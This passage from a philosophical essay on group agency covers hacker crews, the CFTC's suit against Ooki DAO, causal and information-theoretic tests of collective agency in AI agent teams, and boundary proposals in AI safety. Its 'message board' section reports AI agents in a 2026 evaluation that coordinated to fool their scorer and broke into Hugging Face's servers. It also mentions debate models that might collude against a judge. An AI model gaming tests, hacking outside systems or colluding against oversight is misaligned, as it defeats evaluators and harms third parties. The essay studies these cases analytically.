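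Some of the crews that formed within Anonymous come much closer to passing the test. LulzSec, which broke into a series of corporate and government systems in the spring of 2011, had about six core members. They chose targets in private chats, and one of them, Jake Davis, wrote many of the public statements. Unlike Anonymous, LulzSec could disown an impostor. It announced in June that it was disbanding after 50 days, but the next month it planted a false report of Rupert Murdoch's death on the website of *The Sun*. One lapse of this kind needn't disqualify it, since individual people also go back on what they announce and still count as agents.

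Hector Monsegur, one of LulzSec's leading members, began working for the FBI in June, after agents came to his home. He kept taking part in the crew's discussions while reporting on them. A group can still be an agent if one member only pretends to share its aims, and most companies probably have a few such members. But if the FBI had recruited most of LulzSec and chosen its targets, the crew would have been a puppet like Peacocke's, however convincing its announcements were.

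### Suing a decentralised organisation

Unlike the thieves and Anonymous, Ooki DAO had a published procedure for making decisions. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that coordinates through *smart contracts*, programs that carry out their terms automatically. These programs run on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can alter.

The organisation began as an ordinary company, bZeroX, whose founders Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a trading system on the Ethereum blockchain. Users put up collateral and borrowed against it to bet on the price of one virtual currency relative to another. The company held *administrator keys*, with which it could rewrite the contracts, redirect the money in them or suspend trading. In August 2021 it handed control of the keys to the holders of a voting token. It did so to try to put the system beyond regulators' reach,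 according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) filed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States. The complaint quotes one founder telling users that when regulators came asking, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

From then on, according to the complaint, the organisation could act on the trading system only through a vote. Any token holder could make a proposal, which usually went first to an online forum. If it found support there, it might go to a non-binding "snapshot" vote and then to a binding vote on the blockchain, in which votes were proportional to tokens held. Individuals authorised by the organisation then carried out the proposals that passed. The token holders approved a budget for marketing, development and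 legal costs in this way in September 2021. That December they voted to compensate people who had lost money in a theft and to rename the organisation from bZx DAO to Ooki DAO.

In September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced a $250,000 settlement with bZeroX and its founders, and sued Ooki DAO itself. It alleged that the organisation was offering trades that the law allows only on regulated exchanges, taking customers' orders and collateral without registering, and failing to check who its customers were. Ooki DAO had no address or officers, so the regulator delivered the lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website and a post on its forum. The token holders discussed the case on the forum and held a snapshot vote on how to respond.

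Four outside groups, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked the court to rule that nobody could sue a DAO in this way. Some of them argued that a DAO was a technology and not a group of people, so suing it was like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that the regulator could have sued bZeroX for what it did with the keys, and that the token holders now controlled the same keys. The regulator was suing, as a body, the people who chose how to use them.

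Orrick then asked whether that body was an *unincorporated association*, a kind of group that can be sued in its own name without having registered. California law requires two or more people who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. He held that the token holders met this description because they had accepted tokens that gave them a say, could have sold or given them away, and shared the purpose of governing the DAO. Those who voted against a proposal that passed, or didn't vote on it, shared that purpose too. The group must also use a common name in circumstances where fairness requires the law to recognise it. Orrick thought fairness required this because the trading system was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible".

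Much of this reasoning is functional. Orrick looked at who controlled the keys and how they used them, and the lack of a registration did not matter. But the fairness argument, that somebody ought to answer for a harm, gives a court a good reason to find a defendant without giving any evidence that the defendant has beliefs and goals.

The requirement of a lawful purpose has nothing to do with agency either. California courts have held that street gangs are not unincorporated associations, because their purposes are criminal. Boyle's ring would presumably not qualify for the same reason, although it was an enterprise under RICO. The two laws cover different groups because RICO exists to convict racketeers, while the law on unincorporated associations lets groups take part in ordinary lawsuits.

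Ooki DAO never appeared in court, which Judge Orrick attributed to a "strategic decision". He ruled against it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) and imposed a penalty of $643,542, the statutory amount for three violations. Because nobody contested the case, he took the regulator's well-pleaded allegations as true, so the judgment supports any general view about DAOs less strongly than a decision after a trial would have.

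Ooki DAO's failure to respond to the lawsuit is hard to interpret. A person who decides not to defend a lawsuit is still an agent, and the snapshot vote suggests that the token holders did consider the matter together. But the organisation had nobody with clear authority to answer a court. It had a website, a forum and a Twitter account, so it could make offers to traders much more easily than it could take responsibility for them.

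### Who belonged to it?

The regulator counted as members only the people who had used their tokens to vote. One of its commissioners objected. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*, imagines two token holders at a time when the only vote is on something unrelated to the law. The one who votes becomes a member and may be personally liable for anything illegal the organisation does, while the one who doesn't vote does not become a member. Even someone who votes for the organisation to start obeying the law becomes a member, so the safest course is never to vote. Mersinger would have held Bean and Kistner liable for aiding and abetting the violations, which depends on what they did and not on whether they were members.

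Orrick suggested a wider definition of membership. He wrote that people who held tokens without voting also seemed to be members, because the purpose of holding a token was to be able to vote, and nobody had proposed another purpose. An obvious alternative is to profit if the token's price rises. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, a law firm's commentary, finds it unclear whether he meant to define membership for liability or only for serving the lawsuit. The question did not become urgent, because the judgment made no member personally liable, as Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* reported.

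For List and Pettit, a group agent's members are the people who make it up and whose contributions produce what it does. Neither legal definition picks them out very well. A developer who owns no tokens but rewrites the contracts when a vote requires it does more to make the organisation an agent than somebody who bought tokens in 2021 and forgot about them. A government that stays silent at NATO lets a decision pass and must then accept it as an ally, whereas a silent token holder has promised nobody anything. Silent token holders are more like shareholders in a large company, who can vote at its meetings but mostly don't.

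The voters still matter because they decide what the organisation will do. The regulator's definition is therefore closer to the functional one than Orrick's, though Mersinger is right that using it to distribute fines would be unfair.

### Votes that don't fit together

Ooki DAO's token holders voted on each proposal separately, so an organisation like it can face the same discursive dilemma as the tenure committee. Suppose three people hold all the tokens of a DAO. They agree that its treasury can't both repay the victims of a theft and pay for more developers unless the DAO raises its fees.

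| | Share of tokens | Repay victims? | More developers? | Raise fees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | 35% | Yes | No | No |
| Faye | 25% | No | Yes | No |
| Result | | Yes, by 75% | Yes, by 65% | No, by 60% |

The organisation has now committed itself to spending money that it has refused to raise. Unequal holdings don't prevent this, because any two of the three holders can outvote the third. If Dora held 51 per cent of the tokens, the contradictions would disappear, but only because she would be Pettit's dictator with many hands and decide every vote herself.

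Because tokens can be sold, the organisation faces a risk that the tenure committee didn't. The people who vote in September may have sold their tokens by December, so two votes can conflict even if each was unanimous. New members of a committee usually accept its earlier decisions as a starting point, but someone who bought tokens last week may not know what the organisation has already decided.

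The forum and the snapshot vote offer some protection because, like Pettit's straw vote, they give people a chance to notice a conflict before the final vote. They prevent contradictions only if somebody looks for them and the others care. A DAO could go further and require anyone who proposes spending to state where the money will come from, which would make the budget a single question instead of three.

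### What code adds

In most groups, a decision has an effect only if members go along with it. Smart contracts, which are programs that can carry out a decision automatically, can remove some of this dependence. If a binding vote itself releases the money, a member who voted against the payment can't hold back his share, and a treasurer can't forget to pay. This helps an organisation meet one of List and Pettit's standards, that its actions should follow from its attitudes.

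It doesn't help the group meet the standard that its attitudes should fit together, and may even make failures worse. If Dora, Emil and Faye had a human treasurer, she would point out that the treasury couldn't cover both payments and ask what to do. A program would repay the victims, pay the developers until the money ran out, and then stop.

Smart contracts also resemble the binder at the chemical plant, with its fixed response to every warning light. When a trader's losses grew too large, the contracts automatically sold his collateral, as programmed. In February 2020, before there was a DAO, somebody allegedly manipulated the outside prices the system relied on and made improper profits from trades that the contracts carried out as written. The company had to use its keys to suspend trading and rewrite the code. The people who held the keys, rather than the contracts, were able to deal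 with a situation the code didn't cover.

The handover to the token holders probably made that capacity slower, since a proposal could now go through a forum discussion and two votes. Votes also did not control all of the organisation's funds. In November 2021 a thief tricked one of its developers and, according to the CFTC, used him to reach the funds and steal them. Judging whether a DAO makes its own decisions therefore depends on knowing who can move its assets without a vote, as well as knowing its voting rules.

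Ooki DAO was still the most plausible group agent of the three networks. It had a procedure for deciding new questions as they came up, its own money, and people who carried out its decisions. How far those decisions were the group's depends on how its tokens were distributed, since founders with enough of them could have kept running the business by winning every vote.

The token-voting organisation's structure also made it hard to punish. Orrick ordered it to stop breaking the law, but it had no director who could be jailed if it carried on. He therefore also ordered its website shut down, remarking that this might be the only way to give the injunction any effect. McGinley (2023), in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, noted that the order also applied to outside firms that hosted its website or registered its domain name. Those firms had addresses and officers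 who could respond to the court.

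## Groups of AI agents: measuring collective agency from behaviour

Ooki DAO's programs carried out decisions that people had made. In some newer groups, software also makes the decisions. Developers run teams of AI agents, which are language models that plan and act using tools such as web browsers and code editors. The agents can exchange requests and corrections for hours without a human reading them. List and Pettit's definition of an agent doesn't require a group to have human members, so such a team could in principle meet it.

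In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List suggests that every group agent is a kind of AI system. Agency can run on biological hardware in an animal, electronic hardware in a robot, or social hardware in a company, where people and procedures have the role that circuits have in a robot. Companies and robots both combine information from several sources and have to keep the result consistent.

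List also distinguishes AI systems from companies. People make up a company, whereas engineers only bring an AI system into existence, much as parents do a child, and the system's attitudes can later depart from anything the engineers believed or wanted. In a team of AI agents, the agents are the members, and the engineers are outside the team unless they take part in its decisions.

### Machines that can give their word

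Pettit argued in 2014 that, in practice, only dealings with other agents could establish a group's agency. He contrasted people, who can speak for themselves, with robots, which we can judge only by how they handle their surroundings. Language models have since weakened that contrast. An AI agent can tell another that it will finish the tests by noon, and the other can plan around this. So a team of AI agents could provide the interpersonal evidence that Pettit thought necessary.

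But an AI agent may lack a firm's reason to keep its promises. If it stops running and retains no memory, it has no reputation to protect, unless others keep a record under its name or it hands its obligations to a successor. It may still keep its word because of how its developers trained it, but its promises alone don't show this. As with Exxon, an investigator has to compare what it says with what it then does.

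Such checks are easier with AI agents than with people, because the message logs are often far more complete than a company's minutes. An experimenter can also run the same team hundreds of times and change one circumstance each time, which is impossible with a company like Gulf Oil. We can therefore measure situational robustness, as long as we can say exactly what pattern of behaviour would count as agency.

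### Replacing the group with one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that a group is a collective agent if a simpler model, with a single rational agent in the group's place, correctly predicts both what the group does and what it would do if somebody intervened to change its circumstances. The test does not depend on what the members say or think about each other. It is close to Tollefsen's interpretivism, with a mathematical definition of successful prediction.

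Their models have two layers. One contains the things that happen, such as an action and its result. The other contains the rules, or *mechanisms*, that determine them, including each agent's policy for choosing actions. An agent changes its policy when the mechanisms around it change. Write *c* for all the other mechanisms, F(*c*) for the policy that a decision-maker follows in that context, and U for a utility function, which scores outcomes. The decision-maker is an agent with utility U if, for every context *c*,

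F(*c*) ∈ argmaxₛ E[U | *s*, *c*]

In words, no other policy *s* would give a higher expected score in any context. This is called *best-response* rationality, and the framework also allows other kinds of rationality.

A stone meets this definition if we ascribe to it complete indifference, because then nothing it does can be a mistake. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that also changes its policy between at least two contexts. If S is its action, there must be contexts *c* and *c′* for which

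P(S | its inputs, in *c*) ≠ P(S | its inputs, in *c′*)

Pettit's sunflower fails this requirement because it would keep turning with the sun even if sunlight began to harm it. The definition would still count something that changed its policy for no reason as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility, so calling something an agent is informative only if its utility function rules out some behaviour.

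To compare the detailed model of a group with the simpler one, they use *causal abstraction*. Let τ translate detailed outcomes into simple ones, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention *y* under consideration,

P(τ(V) after *y*) = P\*(V\* after ω(*y*))

where V stands for the outcomes in the detailed model and V\* for those in the simple one. We can intervene on the members, see what they do and summarise it, or we can summarise the intervention and ask the simple model what happens. Both routes have to give the same answer.

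The *actor-critic* system, a standard design in machine learning, shows how this works. Suppose that the actor in a delivery robot chooses a route, and the critic predicts how likely the customer is to leave a tip. The actor wants a high prediction and the critic wants an accurate one, so neither is trying to get tips. The canal path gets the parcel there on time with probability 0.2, and the main road with probability 0.7. Customers tip with probability 0.9 if the parcel is on time and 0.1 if it is late. An accurate critic therefore predicts:

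- Canal path: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- Main road: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor takes the main road. If customers began to tip for lateness, the predictions would become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor would switch to the canal. The actor and critic together always do what a single agent seeking tips would do, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this single-agent model is a valid abstraction. This matters for safety because an established method for finding what an agent has an incentive to influence suggests that neither part has any incentive to affect when the parcel arrives, but the whole system does. However, the single-agent model has no critic, so it doesn't cover tampering with the critic.

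A shared goal doesn't guarantee collective agency. Suppose two agents score two points each if both go to room B, one point each if both go to room A, and nothing if they separate. If both are in room A, neither gains by moving alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both would always choose B, so modelling the pair as one agent gives the wrong prediction if they stay in A. The pair passes the test for group agency if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to it. The five friends had a similar problem when they stayed at home because none knew that the others wanted to go out.

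Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. Every component behind the group's decision follows a policy that never changes with the context, the simple model keeps all the information in the decision's inputs, and every setting of the simple model corresponds to some intervention on the real group. Under these conditions, the group's policy never changes with the context either.

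This matches the verdict on the night crew with its binder, who would keep pulling the same levers in response to the same lights whatever changed elsewhere in the plant. Language models are harder to classify. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so a modeller could describe it as following one unchanging rule for turning input text into output text, and conclude that no team of such models is ever an agent. But the same model can change its plans when told that its circumstances have changed. Whether a team of models counts as an agent may depend on whether the modeller treats that news as an input or as part of the context.

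### Five countries and a thousand voters

Real groups rarely match a one-agent model perfectly, so Jørgensen and colleagues measure how close they come. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gains from her own country's pollution *q*, though by less and less as it rises, and loses from the world total *Q*:

U = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

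The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. The simple model gives each country a single utility function of the same shape, with its own numbers A, B and D. If every country responds as well as it can to the others, it will choose

*q* = A/2B − (D/B)*Q*

The researchers then reduce the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They train a neural network on 1,000 of these reductions to predict how the countries' preferences change, and test it on 500 new reductions. The baseline assumes that the reductions have no effect. The table shows average errors, summed over the five countries.

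| Voting rule | How a country decides | Model's error | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median | Citizens vote for a level and the country adopts the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
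| Random dictator | The country draws a citizen at random and adopts her choice | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The success with VCG is expected because adding up utilities of this shape gives another utility of the same shape. Each country is therefore exactly the agent the simple model describes, and the remaining error comes from estimation. The median result is more informative because no such proof guarantees it. With a random dictator, the same electorate may choose a high level one day and a low level the next, depending on who is drawn. The network cannot predict the draw, so its predictions are less accurate than assuming no change.

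Jørgensen and colleagues don't simulate a permanent dictator, but the result follows from their equations. If A, B and D equal the dictator's own *a*, *b* and *d*, the country will do exactly what the simple model predicts. A tax that changes the dictator's preferences changes the country's in the same way, and nobody else's preferences matter. The researchers come close to saying this when they suggest analysing the random rule through several regressions, each with a fixed dictator. A country of 412 people, the largest in the simulation, could therefore be a perfect collective agent by this test even if 411 of them had no say.

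The causal test can count a dictatorship as a group agent, because it only checks whether one set of preferences predicts what the group does, even if those preferences all belong to one person. List and Pettit would disagree, since on Pettit's view such a country may be just the dictator acting through other people. We could bring the two tests closer together by adding interventions that replace members. In a large country that uses the median, replacing one citizen will usually make little difference. In a dictatorship, replacing the dictator can change everything, so the country lacks what List and Pettit call internal robustness.

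The simulation also avoids the tenure committee's problem, because each country decides only one number and so the majorities can't contradict each other. A harder test would be to have the countries vote separately on pollution, taxes and spending and see whether a one-agent model still fitted. Even if it did, Pettit would object that members' separate aims can produce predictable behaviour without a group agent, as they do in traffic. Jørgensen and colleagues are more permissive and mention a market of buyers and sellers as a possible collective agent.

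They have not yet applied the test to language models, but they suggest using it for *debate*, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. The judge relies on each model to expose the other's mistakes. If the two colluded, they might behave like one agent with a goal other than the truth. A proof that they could not do this would make the judge's verdict easier to trust.

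### Ten copies of a model guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested groups of language models on a guessing game. Each group was made up of ten copies of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that later ones have far surpassed. Each agent named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk, see each other's guesses or find out how many of them there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

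Agents do badly in this game when they all do the same thing. Suppose the target is 300 and ten agents each guess 50. The total of 500 is too high, so they all drop to 20, and the new total of 200 is too low. They can keep overshooting in both directions for many rounds. They do better if some keep their guesses while others change theirs, but they have no way to agree on who does which.

Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information that several things provide together and none provides alone. If two switches control a hall light, knowing the position of one tells you nothing about whether the light is on, but knowing both tells you everything. One of his measures is

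S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error in a round, Xₖ is agent *k*'s guess, and I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. S is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the sum of what each agent's guess predicts alone. To check whether an apparent effect was real, he scrambled the data in ways that kept some patterns but broke the links between agents.

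He ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a *persona*, with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, the agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The groups showed synergy in all three conditions when their data were pooled. But only about 3.5 per cent of them passed the test based on S individually at the 5 per cent significance level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence is therefore about the population as a whole, and we can't use it to identify any particular group as integrated.

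The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted how the total would move only in groups given this instruction, and members of these groups also settled into distinct roles most often. But the third agent's guesses added almost no information beyond those of the best pair. Riedl concludes that each agent was aligning with the shared feedback and that the agents did not form more complex ties.

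Riedl says the prompts turned "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives", which seems too strong because the groups told to think about others did not win significantly more often. Neither synergy nor *redundancy*, the information that agents have in common, predicted success by itself, but groups with plenty of both did better. Three other models gave similar results, while a much smaller one mostly failed to stop overshooting. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the study as an example of how to test the common claim that a team of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts. The study is a good example, but it covers only one game.

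Synergy is also different from agency. Riedl warns that it doesn't imply sophisticated thought, since it appears even in models of how a disease spreads. His measure and Jørgensen and colleagues' causal test can give opposite results. In a dictatorship, the group's signal depends only on the dictator's choice, so that choice predicts the future at least as well as the signal does, and S cannot be positive. The causal test would nevertheless count this group as a perfect agent. That test is better at showing whether the result serves a goal, but Riedl's measure is better at showing whether several members contribute to it.

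*From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that advanced AI agents could form group agents such as fully automated corporations, but leaves open how much a group of identical models can gain from working together. Copies with the same information would probably vote the same way on most questions, so their majority votes would rarely contradict each other. Copies that have read different files can disagree as much as Ada, Ben and Carla did, and would need a way to resolve the contradictions.

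### The message board

In July 2026, AI agents formed a group that nobody had planned. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test, and each was meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave each other messages through a shared software service. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to fool the program that they thought would score them. About 700 of them then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information about the scoring.

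Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes considerable organisation among the agents. The agent that founded the main board passed a dossier of its work to a newcomer, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents that received assignments often delegated parts to others. The agents also marked shared resources with words such as "owner" and "HOLD" to avoid interfering with each other's work, though this sometimes failed and led to conflict.

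Agents also held each other to promises. One promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chances at its own task, then asked for a delay. A second agent told it to "please honor commit", because the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent's written reasoning was reluctant but ended with "We'll honor", though METR could not confirm that the experiment went ahead. In Pettit's terms, the second agent treated the promise as a pledge, and a change of mind doesn't excuse breaking a pledge.

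In another case, an agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of an outsider, and the first complied. The first agent seemed to be accepting the group's decision as a member, although there was no rule about who could cast a veto or on what subjects. Agents' ethical doubts also rarely held back the attack itself. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, while hundreds of others carried on.

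In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that the agents had created a social entity, which he calls the Board. It emerged without anyone designing it, outlasted individual members, contained different roles, and influenced what agents did because they treated its demands as reasons. He places it between a corporate agent and a statistical aggregate. It had no unified way of making decisions, its membership kept changing, and no one could hold it responsible. He compares its independence to that of queues and markets, which people create by their behaviour and then have to adapt to.

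That seems right for the board as a whole. No one could speak for it, and it had several coordinators but no settled way of choosing between them. The agents' separate aims are also a simple explanation for much of the behaviour. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, and 97 showed an interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective.

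This explanation fits less well for the agents that risked their own tasks for the others, though many of them believed they had already spoiled their chances. The case for agency is stronger for some teams within the board. Several had a designated owner, a single project and members who took instructions, which made them better organised than the board as a whole, much as LulzSec was better organised than Anonymous.

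It is hard to tell how robust the board was. The founder's work survived the handover to its successor. But early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including every central coordinator METR had identified in the attack, and the attack soon dwindled. The loss of the coordinators may have ended it, or the remaining agents may have seen that it was producing nothing useful.

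The causal test would require rerunning the agents without their coordinators, or with different information about the scorer, and checking whether the group changed its plans as a single agent would. METR could not do this because it had no access to the main model. It also had far too much material to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable.

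Short accounts can make such a group look more unified than it was. Grinbaum calls this a "Hermon moment", after the mountain where, in the ancient Book of Enoch, 200 angels bind themselves by an oath before they sin. The logs contain thousands of small requests and replies, but no such oath. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) nevertheless describes an organisation whose "new boss assigned jobs across the swarm". METR estimates that this agent sent only about a tenth of the assignments while it was active, and Grinbaum stresses that it was not the main coordinator of the attack. He worries that blaming a rogue collective will draw attention away from the people who designed and supervised the test.

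### People and AI in one group

Most groups that use AI agents also have human members. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies agents as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A collective is human if humans make it up and non-human otherwise. A university tenure committee would apparently become a non-human agent if the university replaced one member with an AI system.

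On a functional criterion, the replacement alone changes very little. If the system gives the same answers as Carla, the majorities still conflict and the premise-based procedure gives the candidate tenure, as before. The engineers who trained the system influenced one member, as Carla's teachers did, but they are not members themselves.

An AI member can still make a committee less robust. Its supplier may update it between meetings, so that it judges the same file differently and nobody knows why. If every committee in the university uses the same system, they may all make the same mistake, so an appeal from one committee to another is less likely to correct it.

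The human members, Ada and Ben, may also come to approve whatever the system recommends. We could test for this by changing its recommendation in trial cases and leaving the rest of the file alone. If the decision always follows the recommendation, the committee has a permanent dictator, but the causal test would still count the committee as a perfect agent. If the supplier also controls the system's recommendations, the committee is more like Peacocke's puppet. The committee starts to look like a group agent again if Ada and Ben read the file themselves and sometimes outvote the system.

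Mixed groups also make promises through machines. If an airline's booking assistant promises refunds but the staff ignore the promises as errors, the assistant is not a spokesperson in Pettit's sense, just as a press office is not one if nobody acts on its statements.

It can be hard to decide who should be held responsible for the harm such groups do. List cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody adequately responsible. List expects similar gaps with AI systems, because a system may cause harm even when its operators, owners and designers have all taken proper care. In a group that combines people and AI, both kinds of gap could occur together. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if engineers have built them to function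 as moral agents, or if somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability.

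## Should an AI respect the boundaries that the criterion draws?

An AI agent that buys, negotiates or writes software on somebody's behalf regularly encounters groups that its instructions don't mention. It has to work out which ones it needs permission from, and what it may do if they refuse. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that such systems should respect the boundaries of other agents, meaning the lines between what belongs to an agent and what lies outside it. If the proposal covers organisations, an AI needs a way to tell which organisations have boundaries and where those boundaries lie.

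### Skin, fences and borders

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) argues that game theory has left out the layer every living system needs to separate it from its surroundings. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer network's firewall, and a national border. A boundary in his sense has to mark a real separation, not just any rule or preference, so a system does not entirely determine where it ends.

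His main argument comes from bargaining theory. Each side in a negotiation has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail, and standard theories use the fallbacks to work out a reasonable deal. Suppose an AI is buying boilers for a landlord from a manufacturer called Tarn. The landlord could get the same boiler elsewhere for £1,500, and Tarn could sell it to somebody else for £1,100. If both sides care only about money, the mathematician John Nash's solution is the price *p* that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

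(1,500 − *p*) × (*p* − 1,100)

The formula gives £1,300, halfway between the two. But if the AI can threaten to sabotage Tarn's other sales, so that Tarn would get only £700 for the boiler after refusing, the formula gives £1,100, and the landlord saves £200 on each boiler without offering anything in return.

Nash noticed that fallbacks can depend on what happens during the talks. Critch answers that a fallback stays fixed only if something protects it, as when people who dislike an offer can go home. To identify each side's fallback, he would look first for a physical barrier between them, then for a convention that protects the fallback, and if there is neither, for a rule they would have accepted before knowing which side they would be on. Tarn has no home to go to, but property law and the customs of trade similarly protect its freedom to sell to somebody else.

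Critch's account of boundaries doesn't require the protected party to be an agent. He deliberately includes living systems that might not be agents, such as a person who isn't behaving with much purpose or a country whose government disagrees with itself. By the functional criterion, a state too divided to settle on any policy might stop being an agent. It would still have a boundary in Critch's sense, which seems right, because a constitutional crisis doesn't entitle neighbouring countries to invade.

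The idea also has a mathematical version. It divides the world at time *t* into the inside of a system (V), its environment (E), and a boundary made of perceptions (P) and actions (A). *Infiltration* is then

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Infiltration is how much information the environment gives about the system's next internal state and next action, once we know its current internal state, actions and perceptions. If infiltration is zero, the outside world affects the system only through what the system perceives. An email to Tarn's sales desk reaches the company as a perception, but an intruder who edits Tarn's price list changes its internal state directly, unless we count the hacked server as part of how Tarn perceives.

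A modeller can apply this measure to an organisation without asking whether it has beliefs, but the measure is a poor guide to what an AI should respect. A secretive cartel scores well on it, and lying to an organisation doesn't count as infiltration, because the lie arrives through an ordinary channel such as email.

### Consent to cross

David Dalrymple, who until recently ran a British government programme on safe AI, wanted to use boundaries for an explicitly moral purpose. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, which uses his online name, he says he hopes to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. The other participant asks whether he means the boundaries of humans, to some degree those of plants and animals, and "maybe nations, institutions, and other things". Dalrymple agrees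 "to first order". Yet *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes his favourite goal, to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", and a ministry is presumably not sentient, so organisations were marginal to his proposal.

Applying this idea to groups is awkward. Dalrymple thought an AI that only guarded boundaries against outside threats could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which grows inside the boundary. Similarly, an AI that guarded a charity could keep out burglars but would have to ignore a treasurer who was emptying the account. The charity's members would surely want help, but they might have trouble asking for it if the treasurer also handled the charity's email.

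Some boundary crossings are welcome, as in Dalrymple's example of a patient who consents to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An AI that protected her skin without accounting for consent would stop the surgeon. Dalrymple credits Critch with the idea of *boundary protocols*, which would govern when a boundary may open, but says he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) gives an example of an informal protocol, in which a party host tells people whether they are invited and when to leave.

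We know whom to ask for permission when dealing with a patient or a host. An organisation can speak only through people, and most of the people in it can't give permission on its behalf. The functional criterion adds something to the boundary proposals here, because applying Pettit's test of conversability means finding out whose word the members will act on.

Readers objected to both proposals. One commented on the compilation that people intrude on organisations and communities all the time, and sometimes rightly. He also imagined an AI that takes over the entire economy, waits until humans have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. The compiler answered that a surgeon's intrusion is acceptable because the patient consents, and that an AI which had promised support would be stealing if it withdrew it.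 He was less sure how to handle cases that seem to require weighing one violation against another. The economy example shows why promises matter as well as boundaries, but the compiler's reply to it works only if the AI made a promise.

A commenter on Dalrymple's dialogue suggested that some boundaries have no natural location. Property rights and the authority of towns vary with law and custom, so an AI could follow the boundaries that the law already protects. This is the formal criterion again. It would make AI easier to deploy, but it would leave out anyone who never registered.

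The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, or ARIA (2025), has since redirected Dalrymple's programme because it expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the capabilities that the programme had planned to develop. He announced his departure in April 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), and now hopes that AI systems can become wise enough to recognise moral truths.

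### Agents made of agents

Boundaries can also lie inside other boundaries. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit considers agents made up of smaller agents, such as a corporation and its departments, and argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of them. He uses Dennett's intentional stance to identify them. If it is useful to predict both a whole and its parts by ascribing beliefs and goals to them, he calls the whole a *superagent* and the parts *subagents*. He admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from "a bunch of agents hanging out together".

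Kulveit wants a theory to describe a superagent and its subagents with the same type of mathematical object. He rejects models in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract is not an agent. He also wants the theory to represent goals and beliefs, and to describe conflicts between the levels, including cases where a superagent gains agency and its subagents lose it. List and Pettit's aggregation procedures partly meet these requirements, since their inputs and outputs are both judgments. But a procedure takes the members' judgments as given, whereas a company may try to change them. Kulveit gives the example of a corporation that wants more loyal employees because loyalty would help it achieve its other goals.

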